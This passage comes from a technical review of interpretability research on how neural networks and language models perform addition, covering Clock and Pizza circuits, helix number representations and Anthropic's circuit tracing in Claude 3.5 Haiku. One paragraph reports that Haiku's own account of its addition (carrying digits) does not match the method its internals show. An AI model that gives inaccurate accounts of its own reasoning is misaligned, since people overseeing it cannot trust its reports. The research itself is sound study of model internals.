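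$$\text{logit}(c) \propto \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The second factor is the Clock's score. The first is a weakness of the Pizza because it is zero when the two operands are opposite each other on the circle, which puts their midpoint at the centre. On the 12-hour clock, for example, 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 have different answers but the same midpoint. A network can compensate by using several circles, since a pair that is opposite on one is usually not opposite on another.

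### Telling the Clock from the Pizza

The extra factor makes the two algorithms distinguishable, at least in principle. Zhong and colleagues compared the constant-attention network with one that had ordinary attention, using several tests:

| Measure | Ordinary attention (Clock) | Constant attention (Pizza) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 33% | 99% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.85 | 0.17 |
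| Accuracy with only three circles | 100% | 91.4% |

Gradient symmetricity measures whether a small change to the embedding of $a$ affects a logit in the same way as the same change to the embedding of $b$. The effects match in the Pizza algorithm, which uses only the sum of the embeddings, but generally differ in the Clock algorithm, which multiplies them together.

Distance irrelevance concerns the logit of the correct answer. The researchers calculate how much this logit varies among pairs with the same difference $a-b$, average over all differences, and divide by its variation over all pairs:

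$$q = \frac{\text{average over } d \text{ of } \mathrm{std}(L \text{ for pairs with } b-a=d)}{\mathrm{std}(L \text{ for all pairs})}$$

Here $L$ is the correct answer's logit, std is the standard deviation, and differences are taken modulo 59. A low value means that the logit depends mostly on $a-b$, as the factor $|\cos(w(a-b)/2)|$ predicts for the Pizza algorithm.

The last row comes from removing everything from the embeddings except a few circles. With only one circle left, the Pizza network's accuracy fell to 32.8%, and its errors clustered at particular differences between the operands, as the formula predicts.

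Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks with attention between constant and ordinary. Networks with weak attention tended to become Pizzas and those with strong attention tended to become Clocks, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. Wider networks needed stronger attention to become Clocks. Networks trained on the same task and data can therefore learn different solutions, depending on their architecture.

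### How the MLP layer doubles the angle

The formula with absolute values shows that doubling is possible, but a trained network spreads the computation over hundreds of neurons. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explains how those neurons combine in Pizza networks with 512 neurons. The networks' nonlinear function is ReLU, which leaves positive values unchanged and sets negative ones to zero.

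Nearly every neuron handles mainly one frequency. Its input weights have a phase $\phi$, so it responds most strongly to midpoints in a particular direction. Its output weights have almost exactly twice that phase, $2\phi$. The phases of the neurons that share a frequency are spread fairly evenly around the circle. Yip and colleagues realised that adding up such neurons approximates an integral:

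$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\mathrm{ReLU}\left[\cos\left(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}+\phi\right)\right]\cos(wc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

Each neuron contributes one thin rectangle to the area under a curve, as in numerical integration. The total is the Clock's score, which the network then multiplies by the Pizza factor. In the main network studied, the sum over neurons differed from the exact integral by only 3% to 5%.

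A network can use the Pizza algorithm internally and still produce outputs like the Clock's. The network's complete logits fitted the Clock formula better than the Pizza formula ($R^2$ of 0.98 against 0.86, where 1 is a perfect fit) because most neurons also contain a small component at twice their main frequency. This component contributes most toward the correct answer when the operands are opposite each other, which is when the Pizza algorithm fails.

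He and colleagues describe the neurons as cooperating by majority vote. In their analysis, each neuron adds a signal that favours the correct answer, plus unwanted terms that depend on its own phase. Most of the unwanted terms cancel when the phases are evenly spread. For 8 + 7 modulo 23, the total has its highest peak at 15 and false peaks half as high at 16 (twice 8) and 14 (twice 7).

The bag of heuristics also relies on many small votes, so we can't distinguish the two accounts of language models by the number of votes. It is more useful to compare how the neurons casting them relate to one another. In these small networks, one formula with different frequencies and phases describes nearly every neuron, whereas Nikankin and colleagues report a mixture of unrelated types.

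### One algorithm or several?

McCracken and colleagues argue that the Clock, the Pizza and the solutions in networks without attention are all versions of one method, based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem implies that the remainders after division by 7 and by 13 together identify any whole number from 0 to 90. For instance, if the remainders are 3 and 10, the number must be 10. One can therefore add modulo 91 by adding modulo 7 and modulo 13, then finding the only number from 0 to 90 that matches both results.

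A wave can pick out such a class of numbers. With the modulus 66 and $k=11$, the wave repeats every 6 numbers and is positive when the remainder after division by 6 is 5, 0 or 1. When the modulus is a prime such as 113, no exact classes of this kind exist, but a wave still picks out numbers that are close together on its circle. McCracken and colleagues call these sets approximate cosets. Each frequency rules out some candidates, and only the correct answer scores high at every frequency. The researchers found this pattern in networks with one to four layers, both with and without attention.

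The unification convincingly describes what the networks achieve, but it is deliberately abstract and leaves open whether they combine the operands in the Clock's way or the Pizza's. A follow-up paper, *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), argues that the Clock, as Zhong and colleagues define it, doesn't arise in practice. In one of the Clock networks that Zhong's team had published, the preactivations of neurons with the same frequency formed a disc, as in a Pizza, rather than the circle that a completed angle addition would produce. Hundreds of newly trained networks showed the same similarity between the two architectures.

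*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) shows why the question is hard to settle from outputs. The Clock formula explains 81% of the variation in artificial data made from the Pizza formula, and the Pizza formula explains just as much of the variation in data made from the Clock formula. The paper's networks, trained modulo 31 with several different learning rules, had a distance irrelevance of 0.976 or more, far from the Pizza range. This is consistent with the discs, because distance irrelevance describes a network's outputs while the discs appear in its first layer, and Yip's puzzle shows that the first layer and the outputs need not match. Researchers agree on the circles, the single-frequency neurons and the final score, but they disagree about the step in between.

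### From clock arithmetic to ordinary sums

In ordinary arithmetic, 8 + 7 is 15, not 3 as on a clock. Going round the circle helps a network that adds modulo 113, because its waves and the answers both repeat every 113 numbers. A language model doing ordinary addition needs a way to keep track of complete turns. A circle with period 10 gives only the last digit, and the circles with periods 2 and 5 found in GPT-J add no further information, because they also repeat every ten numbers.

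A circle with a period of 199 would avoid the problem for operands below 100, whose sum is at most 198. But neighbouring numbers would be less than 2 degrees apart, so the correct answer would score only slightly higher than its neighbours. A model that adds with angles would therefore have to combine short periods, for the digits, with long periods or some other measure of size. Kantamneni and Tegmark claim that language models do this with a helix.

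The training is also very different. Nanda's network trained on the same 3,800 or so sums 40,000 times. Weight decay favoured a compact solution, and the network used its neurons for no other task. Sums appear only occasionally in a language model's training text, and the model uses the same layers for everything else. Nanda and colleagues caution that larger models have larger and more numerous circuits.

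Even networks trained only on addition form tidy circles less often than the famous examples suggest. Among the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained to perfect accuracy on unseen sums, only 34% had embeddings that met their strict standard for circles. With two to four layers, the share was 6% to 12%. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve, and the researchers left the algorithms behind those shapes for future study.

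## The case for a helix and trigonometric addition in language models

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, found such a combination of short and long waves in GPT-2-XL, an older OpenAI model with 48 layers. They first fine-tuned the model, or trained it further, to add two numbers from 0 to 260 in questions such as "Put together 15 and 93." Afterwards it got 99.74% of new sums right.

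Zhou and colleagues applied the logit lens after every layer to track how the answer develops. Between layers 20 and 30, the top-ranked number was seldom correct but often within 10 of the answer, and later layers corrected the remaining error. They argue that a model retrieving memorised sums would produce the answer in one step. That is a fair argument against memorisation, but the gradual approach doesn't favour a trigonometric algorithm over heuristics, because many heuristics that each contribute a little would also converge gradually.

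### Waves in the output

More specific evidence comes from what each layer adds to the logits. For 15 + 93 = 108, the MLP in layer 33 raises the logits of all even numbers. The attention part of layer 40 raises the logits of numbers with the same remainder as 108 when divided by 5 and by 10. Most of the MLPs also raise the logits of numbers close to 108. Zhou and colleagues call raising the logits of nearby numbers "approximation" and raising the logits of numbers with a certain remainder "classification".

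A Fourier transform of these logits splits them into waves with periods of 520, 260, 173.3 and so on, down to 2. A wave counts as high-frequency if its period is 10.4 or less. Across the test problems, a few high-frequency waves stand out in the last 15 layers, with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. Two cycles of a wave with period 2.5 span exactly 5 numbers, so its value at a whole number depends only on the remainder after division by 5, like that of the wave with period 5. The MLPs also have strong low-frequency waves, unlike the attention layers.

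Zhou and colleagues then kept a single wave in the output of every layer and removed the rest. With only the period-2 wave, the model's answers were correctly odd or even 99.59% of the time. With only the period-520 wave, over 96% of the answers were wrong, but the answers formed a bell curve around the right one. A wave that long falls by less than 0.01% between its peak and the next number, so it can indicate the neighbourhood of 108 but can hardly separate 108 from 107. The short waves separate nearby numbers, and in the researchers' example, adding the five strongest waves gives a curve that peaks at 108.

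### Removing high and low frequencies

To find out whether the model needs the waves, the researchers filtered them out. They replaced a layer's output with the nearest vector that contributes nothing to the number logits at the chosen frequencies. Accuracy on the test problems changed as follows:

| Layers filtered | Without low frequencies | Without high frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 99.1% | 78.4% |
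| MLPs only | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

When the MLPs lost their low frequencies, the model still got the last digit right, but its answers were off by 10, 50 or 100. When the attention layers lost their high frequencies, its answers were off by less than 6. Zhou and colleagues conclude that MLPs mainly supply the size of the answer and attention layers mainly supply its remainders.

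The results support the claim about size better than the one about remainders. Removing high frequencies from both attention and MLP layers does far more damage than removing them from attention alone, so the MLPs must supply some of the remainders. The filter also removes only what a layer writes in the format of the output. An attention layer could therefore appear to compute a remainder when it only relays one that an earlier MLP computed, and GPT-J contains heads that do something similar.

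### Where the waves come from

GPT-2-XL behaved differently without general training. When Zhou and colleagues trained it from random weights on additions alone, it reached 94.44% accuracy and showed none of the prominent waves. Its wrong answers were often off by one, as expected from a model that only approximates. GPT-2-small, with 12 layers, reached 53.95%. But when the researchers gave it the number embeddings from ordinary training and kept them fixed, it reached 100% in all five runs. Those embeddings, the vectors that a model looks up for each token, already contain strong waves with periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10.

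General training on text is therefore one source of the waves. *Convergent Evolution* explains why the tokenizer matters for networks that learn addition from scratch. If a long answer is split into tokens of three digits each, the network has to compute each token as a sum modulo 1,000, and it develops circles. If the answer is a single token, several strategies work, and the representation that emerges depends partly on the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the weights).

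Zhou and colleagues also studied GPT-J and Microsoft's Phi-2 without fine-tuning. They put four solved examples in the prompt and found waves with the same periods in the output of the last 15 layers. They didn't repeat the filtering on these models, so this evidence is only correlational. They could study only the wrong answers of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2, because the internals of those models are not public. All of the errors by the two GPT models were multiples of 10, as were 87% of PaLM-2's. This is consistent with a model that handles the last digit separately, but forgetting to carry can also make an answer wrong by 10, so the errors are weak evidence that these models use waves.

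### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark studied ordinary models from the start, having them add numbers below 100. They did most of their analysis on GPT-J because its neurons are simpler than those of Llama 3.1-8B, although it adds less accurately.

The researchers had found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in GPT-J's stream after the first layer. In a blog post about the paper, Subhash Kantamneni points out that it is unclear how a model could use such waves alone to tell which of two numbers is greater. So the researchers also looked for a direction that tracks size, using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. For numbers from 0 to 99, a number's position along the strongest direction rises almost in a straight line. For numbers from 0 to 360, the position jumps at 100, which suggests that GPT-J represents three-digit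 numbers differently. This is one reason the study stops at two-digit operands.

Combining the line with the waves gives the proposed representation of a number $a$:

$$h_a = C\,B(a)^{\top}$$

$$B(a) = \left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \ldots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_k},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_k}\right]$$

Here $h_a$ is the stream at the number's token, and $B(a)$ is a short list of functions of $a$. The matrix $C$ gives each function's direction in the stream. With one period, the points wind around a circle while moving steadily along a line, like the steps of a spiral staircase. Kantamneni and Tegmark use four periods (2, 5, 10 and 100), so four circles share one line, and they call this shape a generalized helix.

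The list has nine entries when $k=4$, but only eight vary, because the sine for period 2 is zero at every whole number. The evidence for the periods is uneven. The peak at period 2 appears in a Fourier transform of 360 numbers but disappears with 361, and the researchers call this sensitivity a limitation. They chose period 100 partly because that wave is strong and partly because people write numbers in base 10. Experiments on the model's behaviour are needed to test whether these are the right periods.

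To fit the helix at each layer, the researchers collect the streams at the first operand's token and reduce them from 4,096 dimensions to their first 100 principal components. They then use linear regression to find the coefficients that best reproduce these vectors from $B(a)$, and convert the result back to 4,096 dimensions.

### Patching in the helix

A good fit might still describe something that the model ignores. Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore put the fitted vectors into the model. Suppose GPT-J is running on "12 + 59 =". At the token 12, the researchers replace the stream with the helix's version of 36 and measure how much the logit of 95, the answer to 36 + 59, goes up. They average over 100 pairs of problems and compare the helix with other ways of approximating the same vector. The table gives the effect of each at its best layer:

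| Vector put in place of the original | Rise in the logit of the right answer |
|---|---|
| The complete stream from the other problem | 8.34 |
| Helix (four circles and a line) | 7.21 |
| Four circles without the line | 6.83 |
| Nine strongest principal components | 6.13 |
| Polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 |

The helix achieves 86% of the effect of the complete stream. It also has a larger effect than the nine principal components, which is a demanding comparison because they capture as much of the data's variation as any nine directions can. Some of that variation is unrelated to addition, and the helix seems to isolate the part relevant to addition. Leaving out the line reduces the effect only slightly, probably because the circle with period 100 already gives the size of any operand below 100.

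Because a formula with nine functions might fit almost any 100 vectors, the researchers assigned the numbers to the vectors in random order and fitted the helix again. Patching in this shuffled fit had no appreciable effect on the model's answer. They also fitted the helix to 80% of the numbers and patched in its predictions for the other 20%, which still did better than the principal components. Finally, they fitted a helix with period 100 to all the numbers that don't end in 3 and then located 3, 13, 23 and so on in it. Each landed about where it should, with 93 between 89 and 95.

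Removing the helix's directions from the residual stream harmed addition roughly as much as removing the entire stream at that token. The helix is therefore nearly sufficient and apparently necessary for addition in GPT-J, although it works less well on some other tasks. Patching the operands in Pythia and Llama gave similar results.

### Waves in other models

Later studies found periodic number representations in many newer models. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (Kadlčík, Štefánik et al., 2025) examined the embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999 in the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 families. Because a model has only one embedding for each number, the researchers trained probes on 95% of the numbers and tested them on the rest. A probe can identify numbers it wasn't trained on only if the embeddings follow a regular pattern. A probe built from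 sines and cosines was almost always right, and it did better than probes that assume numbers are encoded along a straight line or as binary digits. It scored zero when the researchers shuffled the embeddings.

In the smallest Llama 3 model, the probe misread only 0, 4, 977 and 999. After the researchers adjusted the embeddings of those four numbers to fit the wave pattern, the error rate on additions involving them fell from 17.6% to 13.0%. The experiment is tiny, but it suggests that the later layers rely on the pattern.

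OLMo 2 32B gets only 0.05% of additions wrong, even though its number embeddings look little like waves. Its later layers may still build circles from those embeddings, but accurate addition evidently doesn't require the embeddings themselves to be periodic.

In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) used wave-based probes to read numbers from every layer of six models, not only the embeddings. The models came from three families and were processing ordinary sentences about topics such as medicine and cooking. The probes were over 90% accurate in most cases. In Llama 3.2-1B, a probe trained on one middle layer also worked on the others, so the format changes little across layers. The exceptions were mostly the first and last layers, where the information about a number is spread over many more dimensions.

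These results make it plausible that language models generally represent numbers as a helix, or something close to it. But the results cover only numbers in the model's input. The trigonometric account of addition also requires the model to produce a representation of the sum, which isn't in the input.

### How GPT-J gets from two helices to one

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J uses a version of the Clock algorithm, in four stages:

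1. The model represents $a$ and $b$ as helices, each at its own token.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token.
3. MLPs 14 to 18 combine them into the helix for $a+b$.
4. MLPs 19 to 27, with help from a few heads, turn this helix into logits.

The researchers tested for the new helix by fitting the residual stream at the last token with the same nine functions, now applied to $a+b$. At some layers, patching in this fit restored the right answer better than patching in the 27 strongest principal components. So the stream contains a helix for the sum, and later layers respond to it.

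The transport stage involves few components. GPT-J has 448 attention heads, and patching the 20 most important achieves 83.9% of the effect of patching all 448. These 20 heads fall into three groups by what they write. Eleven attend to the operands and pass on the helices of $a$ and $b$, mainly for MLPs to use. Five late heads attend to the last token, take the helix of the sum from earlier MLPs and write it toward the output. These five resemble Zhou's attention layers. The remaining four, in layers 15 to 18, handle all three helices.

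The researchers then restricted each head to its assigned role, for example by letting an operand head write only the helices of $a$ and $b$. The 20 heads kept almost 80% of their combined effect. Only the four mixed heads could help create the sum, so the MLPs must do most of that work.

Eleven MLPs, those in layers 14 to 27 except 15, 24 and 25, account for 95% of the effect of all 28. An MLP's direct effect is the part of its total effect on the answer that reaches the logits without passing through any later component. From layer 14 to layer 18, the helix of $a+b$ describes the MLP outputs increasingly well, and most of their effect is indirect. At layer 19, the helix starts to fit less well and the direct effect grows. This is what one would expect if the earlier MLPs build the sum's helix and the later ones translate it into an answer.

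### One percent of the neurons

Besides the outputs of whole layers, Kantamneni and Tegmark examined the inputs to individual neurons in GPT-J. They ranked the neurons using an approximation that estimates each one's effect without patching it, and kept the top 4,587, about 1% of the total. With the others fixed at their average values, the model still got 80% of the prompts right.

Heat maps of these neurons' preactivations show regular stripes, and the most common periods are again 2, 5, 10 and 100. The researchers fitted each neuron with one formula:

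$$N(a,b) = \sum_{t\,\in\,\{a,\,b,\,a+b\}}\left[c_t\,t + \sum_{T\,\in\,\{2,5,10,100\}} c_{T,t}\cos\left(\frac{2\pi}{T}(t-d_{T,t})\right)\right]$$

Each neuron responds to a mixture of the first operand, the second operand and their sum. The number $c_t$ sets the strength of the straight-line part, $c_{T,t}$ sets the strength of a wave, and $d_{T,t}$ sets where that wave peaks. For example, a neuron with a strong wave for $T=10$ and $t=a+b$ that peaks at 5 responds most to sums that end in 5, such as 36 + 59.

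The formula has 27 adjustable numbers for each neuron and has to match the neuron's preactivation on up to 10,000 problems. When the fitted values replaced the real ones, the model kept roughly 75% of its performance, which would mean it solved about 60% of the sums. The fit was better for neurons with more influence on the answer. Terms in $a$ and $b$ dominate the formulas in layers 14 to 18, and terms in $a+b$ dominate from layer 19 on. The neurons' inputs change at the same layer as the MLPs' outputs.

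These fits are the strongest evidence that the helix is part of the computation, because they explain much of GPT-J's behaviour with a single kind of formula. But they leave a quarter of the performance unexplained. Because the formula already contains terms in $a+b$, a good fit also doesn't show how the neurons compute the sum from the operands. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate that step.

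### Reading out 36 + 59

Working through a single sum makes the proposal more concrete. On each circle, the angle of the sum is the total of the operands' angles, with complete turns removed:

| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Angle of the sum | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The sum is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
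| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | Its last two digits are 95 |

The model now has to choose a number. With the four periods of the helix, the readout that Nanda and colleagues described for small networks gives each candidate $c$ a total score of

$$S(c) = \sum_{T\,\in\,\{2,5,10,100\}}\cos\left(\frac{2\pi(95-c)}{T}\right)$$

| Candidate | T = 2 | T = 5 | T = 10 | T = 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
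| 95 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 94 or 96 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 93 or 97 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 1.49 |
| 90 or 100 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| 85 or 105 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 |

With the largest circle alone, 95 would score only 0.002 higher than 94. The small circles increase that gap to 2.88. They don't separate 95 from 85 or 105, which have the same last digit, so the correct answer scores only 0.19 higher than these. Most of GPT-J's wrong numerical answers are indeed off by 10. A model can still assign the correct answer a much higher probability if it scales the scores up. Multiplying them all by 20, for instance, would make 95 about 45 times as likely as 85.

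The four circles leave 95 tied with 195, which also scores 4 because the two numbers differ by 100 and every period divides 100. The straight-line part of the helix could break the tie. Kantamneni and Tegmark also found that many of the late neurons promote answers in a pattern with period 200, and they suggest this may separate the numbers below 100 from those above.

The calculation is an idealised illustration because it gives all the circles equal weight and perfect precision, while in GPT-J's fitted helix the circles with longer periods tend to be larger. The late neurons promote and suppress answers periodically, but Kantamneni and Tegmark report that simple trigonometric functions describe these patterns poorly.

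### Why a model would not simply add along a line

A model that represents size along a straight line could add two numbers by adding their positions, without using circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that the circles protect against errors. People write numbers in decimal digits for a similar reason, since a slightly smudged 5 can still be read as a 5, while a slightly misplaced mark on a ruler gives a different number.

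"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" tested linear addition on GPT-J's number vectors. It reduced the vectors for 0 to 99 to 50 dimensions and fitted a line, which matched very well ($R^2=0.997$). It then added the positions of two numbers along the line and checked whether the result was closest to the position of the correct sum. For sums up to about 100, this method was right less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J was right more than 80% of the time.

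A rough calculation shows how a line that fits so well can still give mostly wrong sums. The numbers from 0 to 99 have a variance of about 833. If the line leaves 0.3% of that variance unexplained, a typical reading is off by about 1.6, and the total of two readings by about 2.2. The total has to be within 0.5 of the true sum to round correctly, which happens about 18% of the time if the errors are normally distributed. If the model can also compute the last digit of the sum, it only has to choose between numbers 10 apart. The total can then be off by up to 5, and the same line gives the right answer about 97% of the time.

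This is a good reason for a model to keep periodic information about the last digit, but a weaker argument for the Clock algorithm in particular, since any reliable way of finding the last digit would help as much. The researchers also call the test preliminary. It used only one line, fitted to the residual stream after the first layer, and the model might represent size more precisely elsewhere.

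### The harder case of Llama

The account works best for GPT-J and Pythia, which add less accurately than Llama 3.1-8B. In Llama, the operands fit the helix, but the helix of $a+b$ describes the residual stream at the last token considerably less well. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that Llama's more complicated neurons, which multiply two weighted sums, allow other methods. In the blog post, Kantamneni says language models probably combine several algorithms.

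Feucht and colleagues have since found much clearer evidence of circles for the sum in this model. Their probes covered every period from 1 to 150 and reliably recovered the sum's position for periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The earlier helix had no circles for periods 20 and 50, which may partly explain its poor fit.

In the MLP of layer 18, 28 neurons, 0.2% of the total, write strongly into the directions that carry the sum. Setting these neurons to zero reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. Setting all the other neurons in that MLP to zero reduced it only to 86%, mostly through errors on sums of two large numbers. The 28 neurons form six groups, one for each period. Each group's activity repeats with its period, and the group writes to the circle with the same period. Two of the neurons deal with odd and even sums, and without them the model gives more probability to the numbers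 just above and below the right answer. The small circles therefore seem to sharpen the answer in Llama, as they do in the calculation for 36 + 59.

The researchers could also change the model's answer by moving the sum to a different position on the circles, but only after enlarging the circles to ten times their natural size. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a post from Goodfire, the interpretability company where several of the researchers work, acknowledges that this leaves the explanation incomplete. At their natural size, the circles may not be enough to override other information about the answer.

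Results from a smaller related model show that a model can represent the operands on circles without representing the sum that way. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) reports that probes can read the last digit of each operand in a Llama 3.2-1B model fine-tuned on arithmetic, but that the last digit of the sum is almost absent. The Clock algorithm would require the model to compute that digit before it answers.

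## The case for parallel pathways: rough size and exact digits

A person adding 36 and 59 on paper starts with the last digits, writes down 5, carries 1 and then adds the tens. Another way is to estimate that the sum is between 88 and 97, work out separately that it ends in 5, and conclude that it is 95. Researchers at Anthropic found something like this second method in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model the company released in October 2024. In their account, one pathway estimates the size of the sum, another finds its last digit, and later layers combine the two.

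### Replacing neurons with features

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes a circuit of neurons hard to read. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's MLP layers. Each of its units, called features, reads from the residual stream at one layer and helps reproduce the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Training penalises the transcoder for using many features at once, so only about a hundred of the 30 million features in Haiku's transcoder are active at a given token, and many respond to something a person can name.

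Replacing the MLPs with the features gives a replacement model, an imperfect copy of the original. For a smaller research model with 18 layers, the best copy predicted the same next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts, though the researchers had left out the easiest ones. To study a particular prompt, they add error terms, which have no interpretation, to make the copy's output match the original's exactly. They also fix the attention patterns at their original values, so the method can trace what information the attention heads move but can't explain why they attend to one token rather than another.

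With all this fixed, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier features, which the researchers draw as a graph. They cut the graph to about a tenth of its nodes, which reduces the behaviour it explains by about 20%, and group similar features by hand.

The result is a hypothesis about the original model, since a copy can produce the same output by different means. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used the method to study Haiku on many kinds of task. They report that it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples, including addition, come from those successes.

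### From 36 + 59 to 95

The prompt was "calc: 36+59=". To find out what each feature does at the equals sign, the researchers ran all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted the feature's activity with one operand on each axis, as Nikankin and colleagues had done for neurons. The main features on the two pathways are as follows:

| Step | Last digit | Rough size |
|---|---|---|
| Read an operand | The number ends in 9 | The number is near 59 |
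| Bring it to the equals sign | Add something that ends in 9 | Add something near 57 |
| Combine the operands | Add numbers that end in 6 and 9 | Add something near 36 to something near 60 |
| Describe the result | The sum ends in 5 | The sum is near 92 |

Ameisen and colleagues also found a pathway of moderate precision that helps narrow down the sum's size. The pathways meet in features for sums ending in 95, and these features promote the answer.

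The estimate of 92 is off by 3, but the answer is still correct because 95 is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. This method doesn't need a separate step for carrying, because the estimate of the whole sum already includes the 10 from 6 + 9.

### Why there is an addition table

The features that combine the operands resemble entries in the addition table that children memorise. Ameisen and colleagues call them lookup table features, and they explain why some such step is necessary. Suppose that a feature's preactivation is the sum of a part that depends on one operand, a part that depends on the other, and a constant:

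$$f(a,b) = u(a) + v(b) + c$$

It follows that

$$f(1,4) + f(2,3) = f(1,3) + f(2,4)$$

A feature for "the sum is 5" has to be active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, so both terms on the left must be positive. At least one term on the right is then positive too, so the feature is also active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which add up to 4 and 6. Therefore, no feature of this kind can detect a sum directly from the operands.

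A table entry avoids the problem because it responds to a single combination. If "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" each contribute 1 to a feature with a threshold of 1.5, the feature is active only when both conditions hold. A later feature for sums that end in 5 can take input from the entries for 6 + 9, 7 + 8, 1 + 4 and so on.

This explains how the model gets from the operands to the neurons for a particular last digit, which the bag of heuristics leaves unexplained. The proof applies to units that compute one weighted sum and then apply a threshold. Llama's neurons multiply two weighted sums, so they are more flexible and may not need a table.

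### Suppressing one pathway at a time

To test the graph, Ameisen and colleagues intervened in the original model. They set one group of features at a time to the negative of its normal value and measured the effect on later features and the answer.

Suppressing the feature for the 6 in 36 disrupted the whole last-digit pathway but left the features for sums near 92 mostly intact. The model confidently answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the 9 in 59 should give 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The researchers warn against reading too much into the exact numbers. Suppressing the rough-size features of the operands weakened the later size features and left the last-digit pathway working as before.

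Suppressing the entry for 6 + 9 spread the model's probability over a range of about five numbers, as we would expect if the model still had an estimate of the sum's rough size but had lost the last digit.

The changed answers are better evidence than the changed features. Lindsey and colleagues point out that their intervention method guarantees some of the effects on other features, regardless of what the original model does. The answers show that an intervention can make the last digit of this sum wrong while keeping its approximate size right.

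### The schoolbook explanation and other uses of the table

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku for the sum in a conversation, then asked how it got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. But the graph for that answer contained the same table entries and rough estimates as before. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but that its method of adding developed differently during training. A model's description of its own arithmetic is therefore poor evidence for any of the accounts.

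The table entry for 6 + 9 is also active in texts that contain no written sum. One is a list of references that cites volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal was founded, gives the volume's year, 1995. When the researchers replaced the entry for 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9, the model predicted 1998. The same feature was active in a table of astronomical measurements, where one observation started at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes, so it had to end at minute 45.

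The model can also use a sum as an intermediate result. In the line of code "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", the features for 4 + 5 push the model toward answering 9. But they also activate features that use the 9 in the multiplication, and the model correctly answers 27.

### The same jobs in single neurons

Haiku's weights are not public, and the evidence from it depends on the transcoder. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the same jobs in individual neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Meta trained to follow instructions. They used the same 10,000 additions. For each problem, they estimated how much each neuron contributed to the model's highest logits by multiplying the neuron's activation by the rate at which those logits change with it.

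To find neurons involved in a task, such as producing a 7 as the last digit, the researchers compared problems whose sum ends in 7 with all the others. They calculated the probability that a neuron contributes more to a random problem from the first group than to a random problem from the second. This probability is 0.5 for a neuron unrelated to the task, and 1 or 0 for a neuron that separates the groups perfectly.

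For each of the ten last digits, at least one neuron scored at least 0.9 or at most 0.1. The best neuron for sums ending in 1 scored 0.999. On a grid with one operand on each axis, the contributions of such neurons form clean diagonal stripes ten numbers apart.

As a check, Arora and colleagues searched for neurons that track the sum's remainder after division by each number from 2 to 9. They found one that promotes odd sums and one in the last layer that responds to whether the sum is divisible by 5. Both properties depend only on the sum's last digit. For 3, 7 and 9, which share no factor with 10, the scores stayed between 0.4 and 0.6. Llama therefore seems to use only remainders that fit the decimal system, at least for the sum.

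Many neurons also had high scores for the tens digit, but their patterns were noisier. The researchers suggest that these neurons may instead estimate the size of the sum. The experiment can barely distinguish the two possibilities because the sums only go up to 198. For example, a tens digit of 6 means the sum is in the 60s or the 160s.

Some of these neurons also seem to help process dates. An automatic system for describing neurons linked a neuron for sums ending in 7 to years in texts about US presidents, and a neuron for the tens digit 6 to Lyndon B. Johnson, who was president for most of the 1960s.

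The study shows that the jobs Anthropic described exist in another model and don't depend on a transcoder. But its addition scores are estimates, and they don't show the effect of removing only the neurons for the last digit.

### A circuit for each digit

In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) did intervene in Llama. They argue for a different division of the work, in which the model computes the units, tens and hundreds digits in three separate, parallel circuits.

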